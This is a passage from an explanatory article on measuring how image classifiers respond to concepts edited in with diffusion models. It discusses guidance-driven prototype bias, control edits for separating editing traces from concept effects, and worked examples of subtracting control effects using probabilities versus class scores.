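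The rule is only an approximation. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact solution for a simplified case in which each description covers several clusters of pictures. In that case, stronger guidance exaggerates the features that set each cluster apart and draws pictures towards a single "prototypical" one, which the generator would produce if it started from zero noise.

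Pfrommer and colleagues tested this on image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a version of FLUX. Without extra guidance, the pictures for some descriptions divided almost evenly between two looks, such as two colours of flower. As the researchers increased the guidance, the look of the prototypical picture became more common, but the other did not disappear.

This is good evidence for a pull towards particular pictures, but the generator determines which picture is prototypical, and nobody asked people to rate how typical it looked. Pfrommer and colleagues also cite a proof that, under other assumptions, guidance favours pictures at the edge of a category over the most common ones. So strong guidance may exaggerate a concept as well as make it more typical.

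Recent generators still repeat the same imagery. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), wedding rings and hearts recurred in three pictures of marriage by GPT-Image-2, and open arms or released birds recurred in its three pictures of freedom. Six pictures are a small sample, and they do not show whether guidance caused the repetition.

If a researcher asks for more typical stripes, such an editor may also give the zebra a more ordinary head and a cleaner background. The class score could then rise even if the stripes have no effect. When the researcher asks for less typical stripes, the same unrequested changes could raise the score and hide part of the fall caused by the stripes.

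The risk is greatest when researchers use guidance to control the strength of an edit, as Penzel and Denzler did for most of their series. Stronger guidance increases the effect on the rest of the picture along with the concept, so either could cause a steadily rising score. Asking people to rate the head, pose and background separately from the stripes would help distinguish these causes.

### Control edits

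The simplest control edit regenerates the photograph without trying to change it. The method in *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) could produce one. It changes one thing in a photograph's caption, such as the breed of the dogs pulling a sled, and Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match. Before the edit, the method finds starting noise and adjusts the encoding of an empty caption so that Stable Diffusion closely reproduces the original photograph. Keeping the original caption would then give a copy with traces of the process but no intended change.

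Prabhu and colleagues measure a classifier's sensitivity by comparing its accuracy on the edited pictures with its accuracy on the originals, so their result includes any effect of the editing process. Comparing the edited pictures with regenerated copies of the originals would remove much of that effect.

*PRISM* (2025) uses regenerated medical images to check that a model can preserve what it is not supposed to edit, although small text in the images came out badly. *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations* (2020) includes classifiers in its control. ImageNet networks were less accurate on images altered inside an autoencoder than on images the same autoencoder had only rebuilt, so rebuilding alone could not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

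However, a regenerated copy does not reproduce every trace. According to *DinoLizer* (2025), the area outside an edit contains only traces of the autoencoder, while the edited area also contains traces of newly generated material. A second control edit should therefore change an unrelated region of the same size, for example by replacing some of the grass behind a zebra with similar grass. The region should also have about the same amount of detail as the stripes and be about as close to the centre of the picture. Trying several regions is safer, because a classifier may use the grass to recognise the zebra.

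Researchers can also copy the original pixels back into the parts of the image that should not change, as *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) recommends for protecting selected regions. This removes editing traces outside the edited region but not inside it, and the border between old and new pixels may also affect the classifier.

Using several editors helps if they leave different traces. Ding and colleagues used editors that included FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. If unusual stripes lower the score by about the same amount with each editor, a quirk of one editor probably doesn't explain the drop. But editors may share a weakness, such as an autoencoder that smooths fine detail or a tendency to produce ordinary-looking animals.

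Real photographs provide a more independent check because they have no traces of generative editing. Researchers could collect photographs of zebras with typical and unusual stripes, have people rate the stripes, and compare the class scores. However, the photographs will also differ in other ways. For some objects, a physical edit would avoid both problems, such as photographing the same mug from the same position with two different handles.

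### Subtracting the effect of the control

Suppose that, in an invented experiment, removing a zebra's stripes lowers its class probability by 0.30. A control edit of the same size lowers it by 0.08. If the effects of the missing stripes and the editing traces simply add, the stripes account for

0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22

The effects of the stripes and the traces may not add, even if the classifier treats the two independently. The next table continues the example with one rival class whose score stays at 0.

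| Picture | Class probability | Class score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Control edit | 0.82 | 1.52 |
| Stripes removed | 0.60 | 0.41 |

The traces lower the class score by 0.68, and the missing stripes lower it by another 1.11. If an editor could remove the stripes without leaving traces, the score would be 2.20 − 1.11 = 1.09, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. Removing the stripes would then lower the probability by 0.15. The figure of 0.22 is the drop in a picture that already contains traces, where the classifier is less certain. Subtracting class scores instead of probabilities avoids this particular problem.

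The effects of two changes to an image on a class score do not always add. Suppose a classifier gives "zebra" a score of 5 if it detects either stripes or the fine texture of the mane, and −1 if it detects neither. The actual edit removes the stripes and also blurs the mane, so the score falls from 5 to −1. The control edit only blurs the mane, so the score stays at 5. Subtracting the control edit's effect from the actual edit's effect attributes the whole fall of 6 to removing the stripes, although removing the stripes alone would have left the score at 5.

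The control edit might also raise the score, perhaps because the editor made the background more typical. If it raised the probability by 0.05, the calculation would be 0.30 − (−0.05) = 0.35. This calculation is reasonable if removing the stripes changed the background in the same way, but not if only the control edit changed it.

Comparing two edited pictures tests the prototype hypothesis better than comparing an edited picture with an original. Suppose that without editing traces, typical stripes would give a class score of 6 and unusual ones 4, and that the traces lower both scores by 1. The edited pictures then score 5 and 3, and the difference of 2 is correct. Comparing the edited picture with unusual stripes to an unedited photograph that scores 6 would give a difference of 3, because the traces lower only one of the scores.

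This works only if both edits leave equally strong traces. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* warns that autoencoders make larger errors on small regions that show rare objects, and unusual stripes might cause a similar problem. If the traces lowered the unusual version's score by 2 instead of 1, the edited pictures would score 5 and 2, and a third of the difference would come from the editing. Researchers could test for this by making an equally unusual change to something else in the picture, such as bending the boards of a fence behind the zebra.
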